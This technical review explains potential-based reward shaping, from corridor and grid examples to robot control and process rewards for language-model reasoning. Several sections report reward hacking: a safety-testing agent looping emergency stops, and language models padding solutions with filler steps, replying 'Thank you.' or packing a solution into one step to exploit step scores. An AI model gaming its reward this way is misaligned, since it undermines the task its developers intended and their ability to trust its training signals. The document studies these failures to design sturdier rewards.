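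They trained agents on DoorKey-8×8, the key-and-door task that Wang and colleagues also used, with a bonus that shrank each time the agent revisited a position. The table shows how many training steps agents needed to reach the goal reliably. The bonus changes the best policy rarely in the first column, sometimes in the second and often in the third.

| Reward | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |
|---|---|---|---|
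| No bonus | 2.95 million | Never | Never |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 million | 2.88 million | 6.07 million |
| Bonus with repayment | 2.29 million | Never | Never |
| Repayment, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 1.67 million | 1.26 million |

Both versions with repayment leave the best policy unchanged, but the agent learned the task in all three settings only with the second. In the two harder settings, the first averaged about 635 steps per episode, close to the limit of 640 and no better than with no bonus. The ordinary bonus was fastest where it was nearly harmless. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in an easy task the agent may learn too early that the bonuses are worthless. The figures appear to come from one training run per setting, so they are better evidence of large differences than of small ones.

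The second version also found shorter routes than the ordinary bonus, taking 51 steps per episode instead of 62 in the setting where the bonus interfered most. In a small grid with a cliff, where exploration wasn't needed, agents with an ordinary curiosity bonus or with plain repayment failed to reach the goal. Agents that subtracted the average did as well as agents without a bonus. In a much longer version of the grid, no agent learned a stable policy, although agents using the second version earned significantly more reward than those without a bonus.

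### Paying only for the best so far

A designer can also stop an agent from collecting a reward repeatedly by rewarding each level of the score only once. The designer can reward only new best scores, give the highest score as a reward at the end of the episode, or give a one-time bonus for a milestone. The table applies these methods to the corridor, with the one-sided difference for comparison. All totals include the task reward.

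| Payment | Walk straight to cell 5 | Walk to cell 4, then pace | What the state must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided difference | 15 | 52 | Nothing extra |
| Rise above the best score so far | 15 | 4 | Best score so far |
| Highest score, once at the end | 15 | 4 | Best score so far |
| First entry to cell 3 | 11 | 1 | Whether the agent has entered |

All three remove any net gain from pacing, but the state has to include the record listed in the last column. Rewarding new best scores also gives less guidance after a setback. An agent that falls back from cell 4 to cell 0 gets no reward until it reaches cell 5, whereas the signed difference would penalize the fall and then reward each step of the return.

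These shaping rewards can still change the best policy, because the agent keeps the rewards for places it has left. Suppose every step in the corridor gives a reward of −1, and a dead-end room next to cell 4 has a misleading score of 8. The direct walk takes five steps, and a walk that visits the room first takes seven.

| Shaping | Direct walk | Detour through the room |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 |
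| Signed difference | 10 | 8 |
| Rise above the best score so far | 10 | 11 |

The signed difference subtracts the extra points when the agent leaves the room, but a reward for new best scores doesn't, so the detour becomes the better policy. One-time milestones have the same weakness if the agent can reach the goal without them. If every successful route passes all of them, each success earns the same bonus before discounting, so the bonus can't favour one successful route over another.

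The best score so far could itself serve as a potential if it were set to zero at the end of the episode. The agent would then lose all the reward it had received for new best scores, and the guarantee of policy invariance would apply again.

### One peak instead of a sum

In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) looked for flaws in a factory robot's collision avoidance by training an agent to control a simulated worker and provoke collisions. A collision gave a reward of 100 to 200. At other times, while the robot was moving, the agent received up to 1 per step, with more for being closer. To stop the agent from repeating near misses, they used the single highest score.

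When these rewards accumulated, the agent often made the worker walk in front of the robot, which triggered an emergency stop, and then move aside so that the robot restarted. It repeated this until time ran out. Some simulations stalled completely, so Huck and colleagues had to add a rule that ended an episode if the worker stayed too long in the robot's scanner zone, but this did not fully solve the problem.

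Huck and colleagues then gave the agent no reward until the last step, when it received the highest risk score of the episode. They no longer found any reward hacking. Average running times fell by 19 to 61 percent, and the agent found more collisions than random testing did in 24 of 27 comparisons, up from 19 with accumulated rewards. Rewarding only the highest score suits this task because an engineer learns more from one serious collision than from many near misses. They studied only one robot and don't claim that the result holds generally.

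Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, build the same idea into the learning algorithm. Their agent maximizes the largest discounted reward of an episode,

max(r₁, γr₂, γ²r₃, …),

instead of the sum. Standing still in a good state then earns nothing extra. After finding a moderately good state, the agent loses nothing by leaving to look for a better one, because it keeps its best result.

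To act well, the agent has to know what that best result is. Veviurko and colleagues show this with a small example, without discounting. The agent first receives 6 and then chooses between two gambles. One gives 12 or 0 with equal probability, and the other gives 9 or 7. On their own, the gambles average 6 and 8, so the second is better. But the agent already has 6, so its maximum after the first gamble is either 12 or 6, which averages 9. The second gamble's average maximum is 8, so the first is now better. An agent that maximizes the sum would still choose the second.

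Rewarding only the maximum therefore encourages the agent to take risks once it has secured a good score. That may be desirable in a safety test, but the maximum would be a poor objective when later losses matter, since a robot that reached its goal and then damaged itself would keep its full score.

With discounting, an intermediate reward has to be smaller than the goal reward discounted over the remaining distance. Veviurko and colleagues write that the optimal policy doesn't change as long as reaching the goal has the highest reward, but that condition isn't enough with discounting. With γ = 0.99, a goal reward of 1 that is 100 steps away has a discounted value of only 0.37. If the agent has just received 0.4 for an intermediate state, reaching the goal can't improve its maximum, so it has no reason to continue.

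In the main experiments, an agent rolled a ball through a maze in episodes of 1,000 steps that continued after it reached the goal. Certain cells gave a reward, which was higher closer to the goal. When every cell on the way gave a reward, ordinary algorithms could learn the task. As the rewarded cells became sparser, agents trained with those algorithms tended to stay in one of them. The versions that maximized the largest reward still worked, and they also learned two robot-arm tasks that the ordinary version failed to learn, pushing and sliding a puck to a target.

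Part of the advantage may come from easier learning. An ordinary agent's estimate of a state's value depends on its estimates for later states, which keep changing. When the next reward is already the best available, the maximum depends on that reward alone. But the ordinary algorithms in the maze also received rewards for the state they were in, so the results don't show whether the maximum works better than a signed difference.

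## Delta-based rewards during training

The policy invariance theorem concerns optimal policies, but training usually stops before an agent has found one. How well the agent performs at that point depends on the rewards it has received. Two potentials that leave the optimal policy unchanged can therefore produce very different agents after the same number of training steps.

### A head start for the value estimates

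Q-learning keeps a table with a value for each action in each state. After every step, it moves one entry part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Wiewiora compared a learner that receives potential-based shaping with one that receives only the task reward but starts with the potential, Φ(s), added to the value of every action in state s. If both learners have the same experiences, they make the same changes to their value tables.

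The table shows one update in the corridor, for a step from cell 3 to cell 4, with γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 and the cell number as the potential.

| | Shaping, values start at 0 | No shaping, values start at Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Old value of going right in cell 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Best value in cell 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reward for the step | 0.96 | 0 |
| Reward + 0.99 × best next value − old value | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| New value of going right in cell 3 | 0.096 | 3.096 |

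The first learner gets a reward of 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96, and the second gets the same amount from the values already in its table. Since both entries change by 0.096, they still differ by 3, and the same argument applies to the next update.

The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing values within a state, because adding 3 to the value of every action in cell 3 leaves the differences between them unchanged. Such rules include the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest value, ε-greedy, which does the same but occasionally acts at random, and Boltzmann exploration, where the probability of each action depends on the differences between its value and the others. A rule that depends on absolute values, such as "explore until some value exceeds 1", would make the two learners behave differently.

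Wiewiora proved the result for Q-learning and noted that it extends to Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods, including versions with eligibility traces, which spread each update over earlier steps. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the result holds for every learning rule or for neural networks.

For an agent that stores its values in a table, shaping has the same effect as setting the table's initial values, which later experience gradually overwrites. Wiewiora advises initializing the table with the potential instead and leaving the reward unchanged. A neural network has no such table, and an update for one state can change its estimates for many others, so shaping is often the easier way to supply the same knowledge.

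The equivalence also means that a badly chosen potential can slow learning as much as badly chosen starting values. Finding the goal can take exponential time if the estimates start too low, but takes only polynomial time in deterministic environments if they start too high. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a similar finding by Dann and colleagues that the learning speed of ε-greedy agents depends on how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potential.

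### What an agent earns by standing still

The shaping reward for standing still, (γ − 1)Φ(s), is a small penalty where the potential is positive and a small bonus where it is negative. It can still mislead an agent early in training, before the agent has learned the values of the other actions. The table gives the shaping reward for each move from cell 3 under two potentials that differ by a constant everywhere except at the goal, where both are zero.

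| Move from cell 3 | Φ = cell number | Φ = minus the distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| Stay | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Left | −1.02 | −0.97 |

Suppose all values start at zero and the agent tries staying first. With the positive potential, the value of staying falls below zero, so a greedy agent tries something else. With the negative potential, the value of staying rises to 0.002, so the agent stays again, and if it keeps staying, that value climbs towards 2. An ε-greedy agent that acts at random 5 percent of the time moves right by chance about once every 60 steps. At α = 0.1, the first such move raises the value of going right to 0.101, which is higher than the value of staying unless the agent has already stayed more than 51 times.

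Wiewiora's equivalence also explains this. An unshaped learner whose table is initialized with the negative potential starts with a value of −2 for cell 3. Standing still carries no penalty, so it turns out better than this estimate, and the agent does it more often.

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the penalty under a positive potential as a mild discouragement of steps that make no progress. But the penalty can also outweigh the reward for progress. In a corridor of 200 cells with the cell number as the potential, a step forward from cell n earns 0.99 − 0.01n, which is negative beyond cell 99. Stepping from cell 120 to 121 earns −0.21. If the potential is instead minus the distance to the goal, an agent 120 cells from the goal earns 0.21 for stepping away from it. In both cases a step forward still earns more than a step back, but an agent that has tried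 only one of them can't compare them.

### Matching the potential to the starting values

Müller and Kudenko worked out when the first update pushes an action's value in the right direction. If every value starts at Q₀, the first update raises an action's value when

task reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

and lowers it when the left side is smaller. A helpful potential should raise the value of steps to higher potentials and lower the value of all others. Whether it does depends on the task reward and the starting values as well as on Φ.

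Even with a perfect potential, learning can depend heavily on the agent's initial values. In a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko set Φ to the true optimal value of each state, so every optimal step had a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other step a negative one. Agents whose values started at 1 or −1 still hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all repeatedly. Starting at −1, even a poor action can turn out better than expected, and the agent repeats it. Agents that started at zero learned quickly but took longer to become reliable. A slightly pessimistic start, 0.01 away from zero, removed that delay.

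Their remedy is to shift the potential of every non-final state by a constant:

Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1), where b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

Here r is the task reward for an ordinary step. The shift adds b to the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode, which cancels the effect of r and Q₀ on the first update. If each step has a reward of −1, the values start at zero and γ = 0.95, then b is 1 and the potential drops by 20 in every state except final ones.

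Shifting the potential can't correct the small steps that earn a reward of the wrong sign, so Müller and Kudenko also made the potential grow exponentially. They scaled the original score to between 0 and 1 and used 32 raised to the scaled score as the potential. At γ = 0.95, any rise of more than about 0.015 in the scaled score then earns a positive shaping reward, whatever the previous score.

The shift was tested on a grid with tabular Q-learning, using initial Q-values of −1, 0 and 1. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, agents learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if b matched the formula. When each step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift worked in some runs and failed completely in others. Final states keep a potential of zero, so with this shift, ending an episode gives a reward of about 20, even if the episode ends because time ran out. Some agents kept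 returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

The results were less sensitive to b with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Cart Pole, where each step earns 1, agents with b at or below zero learned faster than agents without shaping, and the exact value hardly mattered. Positive values of b ruined performance, probably because they make the potential negative, so that dropping the pole earns a large reward. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and each step earns −1. With the car's speed as the potential, only agents with b = 0 or b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1, roughly the value from the formula, gave the best policies.

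The size of the potential also matters when an agent's values start at zero. In the corridor with a goal worth only 3, entering the goal from cell 4 earns 3 − 4 = −1, so the agent initially learns to avoid the goal. To prevent this, the potential next to the goal has to be smaller than the goal reward.

### Teaching a simulated humanoid to run

Most early tests of potential-based shaping used grids and other small problems, where it often sped up learning considerably. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot, with a policy that controlled ten leg joints. The basic reward encouraged running and turning at the commanded speeds and penalised jerky or strained movement. The researchers added three scores, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned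 legs. They compared three groups of agents, with ten training runs in each. The first group received the scores directly at every step, the second received the changes in the scores, and the third received only the basic reward.

All three groups learned to run about equally well, as measured by the basic reward. The agents rewarded for changes in the extra scores did slightly better and learned slightly faster, but they stood out more for their consistency. The variance between their runs was 0.95, compared with 1.91 for agents that received the scores directly and 2.03 for agents without them. Agents without the extra scores also tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns.

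Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight on each extra score from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The difference-based rewards worked across most of this range. When the direct rewards had large weights, agents pursued the extra score instead of running well, especially when the score was for a fixed upright posture, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The direct height reward kept the robot at an average of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designer's guess of 0.60 metres. With the difference-based height reward, it ran at 0.639 metres. The direct reward would have been the right choice if 0.60 metres had been a real requirement.

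The shaping wasn't strictly potential-based. Jeon and colleagues found that including the discount factor made learning unstable, so they used the plain difference while the agent discounted at 0.99. This left a small state-based reward, but running has no final goal that an agent could delay reaching to collect more of it. Many robot tasks do have such a goal, so *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which trains a model to score a robot's progress, rejects the plain difference.

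### Potentials from foundation models

Jeon and colleagues wrote their scores by hand. In several 2026 papers, the potential instead comes from large pretrained models that can estimate progress from images or text.

In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. Researchers often train such models by labeling each frame of a successful demonstration with the fraction of time elapsed. Those labels always rise, so the model's estimate may rise even as the robot drops a cup. Nie and colleagues also trained on comparisons from flawed and failed attempts, for example that progress is lower just after a drop than just before it. They used the model's estimate as the potential, which they set to zero in final states.

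They tested it on 40 simulated robot-arm tasks in LIBERO, a benchmark with four groups of tasks. The table gives average success rates in percent over five runs. Robometer is another learned model of progress.

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 36.8 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 26.8 |
| With Robo-Dopamine | 36.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 31.7 |
| With Robometer | 34.0 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 40.9 |
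| With Event2Reward | 46.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 |

In the Goal tasks, agents trained with learned progress rewards from either of the older models did worse than agents with no extra reward. The comparison with Robo-Dopamine is uneven because that model received one demonstration per task, while the other two models received about 20 attempts.

After 30 minutes of training on real robots, Event2Reward led to a 60 percent success rate on three precise insertion tasks, compared with 38 percent for Robometer and 23 percent for the task reward alone. On three easier manipulation tasks, the rates were 90, 82 and 67 percent, respectively.

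A separate experiment on four of the LIBERO-10 tasks isolated the effect of the potential's quality. Average success during training was 19.6 percent when the model had learned from elapsed time alone and 36.7 percent when it had also learned from the comparisons. A model that continued training on comparisons alone was best at ranking states after a setback below earlier ones, but its scores varied by only about 0.002 within an attempt. This made the shaping rewards tiny, and agents learned less than with the combined model.

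*Beyond Pixels* (2026) reports that penalizing a robot for all the potential it loses can make training unstable. In manipulation, a near miss is often one step from success, so dropping an object at the last moment wipes out almost all the potential the robot has built up. The paper adds a second potential that counts the milestones reached so far and includes them in the state, so a late failure doesn't erase the earlier progress.

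Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to language-model agents that carry out household tasks and science experiments in text. A frozen model compared the agent's situation with a list of milestones drawn from the task description and one successful example. In all six combinations of agent and environment, success rates were 3 to 8 percentage points higher than when agents were trained only on final success with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task.

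These gains don't show what potential-based shaping achieves by itself. The new method also gave each step its own credit, whereas the baseline gave every step in an attempt the same credit. Zhao and colleagues also deliberately discounted returns more steeply than the potential, so part of the reward depends on the state. If the extra discount factor were 0.9, for example, the agent would receive about a tenth of the new state's score at every step. They state that the method doesn't preserve the optimal policy in general.

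### When the potential is wrong

Foundation models make mistakes, which can lead to a poor potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* tested the effects of a poor potential, using models small enough to run on one graphics processor. From each pair of images, the model chose the one closer to the goal. A second network turned these choices into a potential between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1. The agents controlled robot arms in two simulated environments, Meta-World and Franka Kitchen.

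The main comparison covered five tasks, with five runs each. In all five tasks, agents with this potential learned faster than agents with the task reward alone. Adding the learned score directly to the task reward instead worked about as well in two tasks but interfered with learning in the other three. In a button-pressing task, the potential worked better than a detailed reward written by people with access to the exact positions of objects.

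The vision-language models' choices were often barely better than guessing. They were right 75 percent of the time for opening a microwave, 59 percent for pressing the button and 48 percent for opening a drawer, where always choosing the same image scores 49.5 percent. The Meta-World model also chose the second image at least 80 percent of the time, whatever their order. In the drawer task and a door task, where the labels were no better than chance, agents trained with them still did slightly better than agents trained on the task reward alone.

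The researchers then replaced the model in the door task with a program whose error rate they could set, and trained 20 agents at each setting. Agents learned clearly faster once 60 percent of the labels were correct. When most labels were wrong, agents started out worse than those without shaping, because the potential steered them away from the goal. Even when every label was wrong, they eventually learned the task and overtook the agents without shaping. The paper suggests that the wrong potential may still have made them explore more.

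The potential in these experiments kept changing as new labels arrived, which creates a problem for agents that learn from stored experience. Bahrpeyma warns against updating only one of the two potentials in a stored step. Recalculating both, as the researchers did here, gives valid shaping for the current potential. But every recalculation changes the rewards the agent is learning from, and the invariance theorem doesn't cover how that affects a neural network's learning.

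In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) argue that a poor score from a language model "can only slow learning". They checked this on a three-state problem using four potentials, one of them up to 20 times as large as the task reward, and the best policy was the same each time.

That check missed the case where the score of the final state is wrong. With a potential of 1 everywhere, Hounwanou and colleagues report a best return of 0.71. The return would have been −0.1 if the final state had a potential of zero, so they evidently kept that state's score. In their example, a potential of −10 in the final state and 0 elsewhere would make it better for the agent never to finish the episode. The guarantee covers arbitrary mistakes only if the program ignores the model's score at the end of an episode.

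Slower learning can also mean failure in practice, as it did for the grid agents that hadn't learned the task after 250,000 steps. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can delay learning indefinitely. They also trained agents on a small key-and-door task, but with the shaping switched off, because scoring every step with a language model would have taken weeks on their hardware. Their system succeeded in 9 percent of episodes and an ordinary agent in 28 percent, but without shaping, this result isn't evidence for or against the method.

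## Step-by-step rewards for language models

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. The simplest way to train it by reinforcement learning is to reward only the final answer, with 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, like a reward given only at the exit of a maze. If a solution of twenty steps goes wrong at the ninth, the final 0 counts equally against all twenty. Many researchers have therefore added a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning.

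The earlier definitions carry over to text with little change. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action as the next token (a word or part of a word), which is added to the text to form the new state. Nearly all training uses γ = 1, so the plain difference in score is also the correct form of potential-based shaping.

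### How a process reward model scores reasoning

A program first has to cut the reasoning into steps. It can look for markers such as "Step 2", require a fixed format, or have the model write a special symbol between steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also describes methods that merge neighbouring steps or place the cuts according to the model's confidence.

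A step's score can indicate either whether the step is correct, which human annotators can judge, or how likely the text so far is to lead to the right answer. A program can estimate that likelihood by having a model finish the solution several times from the same point and counting how many attempts reach the right answer.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a lenient version of this method in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. A model wrote eight completions from each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one of them reached the right answer. If the model can recover from a flawed step one time in ten, that step has a 57 percent chance of being labelled correct. Filler such as "Let us continue" doesn't lower the chance of success, so after sound reasoning it gets the same label as a useful step.

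The usual training objective adds up the step scores, as in the formula in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026). The model controls the number of steps, so if every score is positive, it can increase the total by adding steps, just as the corridor agent that received the state's score could by waiting.

### Text that only grows

A language model can't return to an earlier state, as the corridor agent could, because every token makes the text longer. Even repeating a sentence produces a new state. The loop test can't expose a bad reward here because there are no loops to check.

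The neutral move for a language model is a filler step, which lengthens the text without bringing the answer closer. If the total step reward for a solution has no upper limit, the model can always gain by writing more. An upper limit eventually removes the gain from padding, but the step rewards can still change the best policy. For example, if the step rewards of any solution total between 0 and 1 and a correct answer earns 5, the model could give up almost 20 percentage points of accuracy in exchange for the highest step rewards. Only a total that doesn't depend on what the model writes, as in potential-based shaping, rules out this trade completely.

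Some systems don't keep the whole text. Yang and colleagues describe agents that replace earlier turns with a summary, and a method that erases intermediate thoughts. Such an agent could return to an earlier state, so it could repeat the same sequence of states.

### The padded solution

Gao and colleagues were among the first to study this problem in detail. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on MATH, a collection of competition problems. In their main experiments, the total reward was 5 for a correct answer plus the score of each step, which was at most 1.

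The model's solutions became much longer and split into many more steps. In one solution, the model tried to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It began with headings that sounded reasonable but contained no mathematics, such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98 and 0.96. Later steps were a single word or an emoji. "Step ready" scored 0.12 and "Step nothing" scored 0.13. The solution's return was 146.42, which would require at least 142 steps even with perfect scores.

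The process reward model gave the later steps low scores, but those scores were still positive. At 0.13 per step, 39 steps of "nothing" earn more total reward than a correct answer, as do six empty headings at 0.98 each.

Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause by editing correct solutions. They added meaningless steps such as "Step done" at the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the last sentence. The first two edits raised the summed score far above the original solution's.

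Two common remedies also failed some of these tests. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step works only if the penalty exceeds the filler's score, so a penalty of 0.2 would stop "Step nothing" but not "Understand pattern". Dividing the total by the number of steps keeps it bounded, but the model can still raise its average by repeating a step that scores well. Under both remedies, a solution padded with enough copies of its last sentence scored higher than the original.

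### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the step rewards, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.13 gets −0.67. Adding filler steps therefore cannot raise the total. But as with other rewards that are never positive, a model can avoid penalties by finishing early.

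Delta uses differences between neighbouring scores. Let s_k be the score of step k in a solution with K steps. Step k then earns

s_k − s_{k+1},

except that the second-to-last step earns its full score, s_{K−1}, and the last step earns nothing beyond the reward for a correct answer. From step k onwards, the rewards telescope to

(s_k − s_{k+1}) + (s_{k+1} − s_{k+2}) + … + s_{K−1} = s_k.

The return from step k is therefore that step's own score plus the reward for correctness, regardless of how many steps follow. Step scores contribute at most 1 to the return for the whole solution.

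Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current step's score. This reverses the subtraction in potential-based shaping, so Delta isn't a form of it, despite the name. The table compares the two for a four-step solution, leaving out the reward for correctness. For potential-based shaping, the potential is 0.5 for the prompt, the latest step's score for each partial solution, and 0 at the end.

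| Step | Score | Delta reward | Return from here: summed scores | Return from here: Delta | Return from here: potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 |

Potential-based shaping cancels the process reward model's scores over the full solution, so the return from each step is minus the potential of the text before it, whatever the language model writes next. With Delta, the return is the score of the step the language model is about to write, so it gets a higher return for writing a step that scores higher.

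Delta also relies on the training algorithm crediting each step only with the rewards from that step onwards. If all the rewards in a solution counted towards every step, only the first step's score would remain. The algorithm leaves out earlier rewards because a later step normally can't change them, but under Delta it can. Step 2's reward includes −0.3 because of step 3, but that −0.3 doesn't count towards step 3, which keeps its own score of 0.3.

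A filler step that scores 0.98 can therefore still receive more credit than a difficult calculation that scores 0.6, but it can't increase the credit of the steps before it. Applying Clip before Delta removes the differences between steps that score above the threshold, which reduces the incentive to write an empty heading instead of a sound calculation.

### Mostly a repair

The table shows the percentage of MATH problems the model solved after training. The model produces greedy answers by picking the most likely token at each step, and sampled answers by picking each token at random according to its probability.

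| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correctness only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With summed step scores | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Training lasted five epochs, or passes through the questions. The figures for summed scores come from the first epoch because performance got worse after that. Rescaling the scores to a standard range only delayed the decline, and greedy accuracy fell from 29.66 percent after two epochs to 12.36 percent after five.

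Delta raised greedy accuracy by 19.5 points compared with summed scores, but by only 0.10 points compared with using no step scores at all. The 0.10-point gain amounts to five more correct answers on the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set. Clip and Delta together added 43. Gao and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so the five-answer gain could easily be due to chance.

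They also tried the combination on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six, greedy accuracy changed by between −0.42 and +0.86 points compared with rewarding correctness alone, while sampled accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The step scores seem to have contained some useful information, but Delta helped mainly by stopping them from ruining the training. Liu, Xu and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that process reward models often help to choose among finished solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear and rewarding only the outcome can work better.

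### The worst step instead of the sum

A chain of reasoning is often only as good as its weakest step, so researchers who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions commonly rank each solution by its lowest step score. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to training. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that score as its return, and later steps receive zero. In the four-step example, steps 1 to 3 would each have a return of 0.3.

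This return doesn't telescope, but it is bounded, and good steps elsewhere can't make up for a bad one. In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a weighted average that gives low scores much more weight. Filler steps can still dilute a low score, but only slowly at their setting. If the worst step scores 0.2 and each filler step scores 0.9, it takes about 1,100 filler steps to raise the average halfway between the two scores.

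They trained their process reward model on human judgments of individual steps, then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they summed the step scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25. The process reward model gave high scores to steps that restated the problem or planned a solution, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything. By training step 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30 percent, down from 39.5 percent before training.

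Training with the minimum raised the average to 49.3 percent, slightly above the 48.3 percent from training on correct answers alone. It also needed about 30 percent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. Combining step scores for all the problems with known answers for a tenth of them gave the highest average, 53.3 percent.

Most of the mixture's lead on this model comes from AMC23, a small set of contest problems on which the mixture scored 82.5 percent and the other two methods each scored 60.0. Without AMC23, all three averages lie between 45.3 and 46.0. The mixture also had the highest average for the two other models, so it may still have an advantage. However, Cheng and colleagues report results from each run's best saved checkpoint, so the scores don't reflect what happened to some of the runs later.

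When training used step scores alone, the model eventually learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. In the main experiment, this began at step 270. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its scores for these openings couldn't reflect the missing solution that should have followed. Using the minimum step score makes the problem worse because an additional step can lower the minimum but never raise it. This rewards stopping after one harmless remark, whereas summing the scores rewards endless reasoning. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse, because these replies don't contain the correct answer.

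The way a program splits text into steps can create another loophole. In one variant, the calculation that compared a solution with other attempts penalised solutions with more steps. The model learned to put its whole solution into a single step, so the process reward model had no separate steps to judge.

Checking solutions against known answers didn't prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that combined them with answer checks, training collapsed within five updates of the first long, repetitive solutions that the checker accepted as correct. The process reward model hadn't seen such repetition in its training data and didn't penalise it.

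### Progress towards a known answer

An estimate of the probability that the text so far will lead to the right answer is a natural potential. If the probabilities are exact, the signed differences between steps add up to the final result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the starting probability. Rewarding these differences then encourages the same behavior as rewarding the final answer, but gives the model feedback much earlier.

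Researchers have applied this idea to agents that search for information over several turns. In each turn, the agent thinks, sends a query and reads the results. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, wanted to give these agents feedback before the final answer. *A²TGPO* (2026), which builds on their method, describes the reward as the change in the model's probability of giving the known correct answer. The final turn instead receives the reward for the answer.

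Suppose this probability starts at 0.1 and the next four turns take it to 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The turns earn 0.3, 0, −0.1 and 0.5. These rewards telescope, so their total, 0.7, is the last probability minus the first. The agent gets no reward for a useless search and a negative reward for a misleading one.

The design isn't fully potential-based, because it doesn't subtract the remaining 0.8 on the final turn. Final states must have zero potential for the shaping to leave the best policy unchanged. Without that subtraction, an agent that raises the probability to 0.8 and then answers incorrectly keeps the 0.7 it has earned.

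A training algorithm can also distort the sum of the rewards by adjusting each one afterwards. Many algorithms compare several attempts at the same question and subtract an average reward. If the average reward per turn is −0.1, subtracting it from every turn's reward raises the reward for a useless search from 0 to 0.1, and the agent can collect that again on the next turn.

### Turn-level rewards that don't telescope

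Some designs measure a turn's value against a baseline other than the previous state. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the log-probability of the correct answer given the documents a search found with its log-probability given random documents. This measures whether the query was better than chance. But the baseline changes with each search, so the rewards don't telescope. If random documents confuse the model, a repeated query can earn a reward because its documents are less confusing, even though they add nothing new.

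*InfoPO* (2026) trains agents that talk to users. It hides the feedback that followed an action and measures how much this changes what the agent does next. On average, the reward equals the mutual information between the feedback and the next action, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Mutual information is never negative, so an additional turn can't reduce the total of this reward on average. A question can also earn reward by changing the agent's next action, even if it doesn't help the user. InfoPO combines this reward with one for the outcome, and gives the information reward more weight when the outcomes of different attempts provide too little to learn from.

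Some designs penalize filler directly. *StepSearch* (2025) rewards each search for its information gain and penalizes redundant results. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains a model to ask users clarifying questions and rewards each question for the number of pieces of information it elicits, up to a cap. A question that elicits nothing gets no reward for information and still incurs a penalty for the turn. The cap stops one productive question from dominating the training, but with it the rewards don't telescope. With a cap of two, a question that elicits four pieces of information gets credit for only two, while two narrower questions could get credit for all four. The turn penalty has to be large enough to discourage splitting questions this way.

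*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to decide which partly finished searches to continue during training, not as part of the reward. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the agent can't get more reward by prolonging a search.

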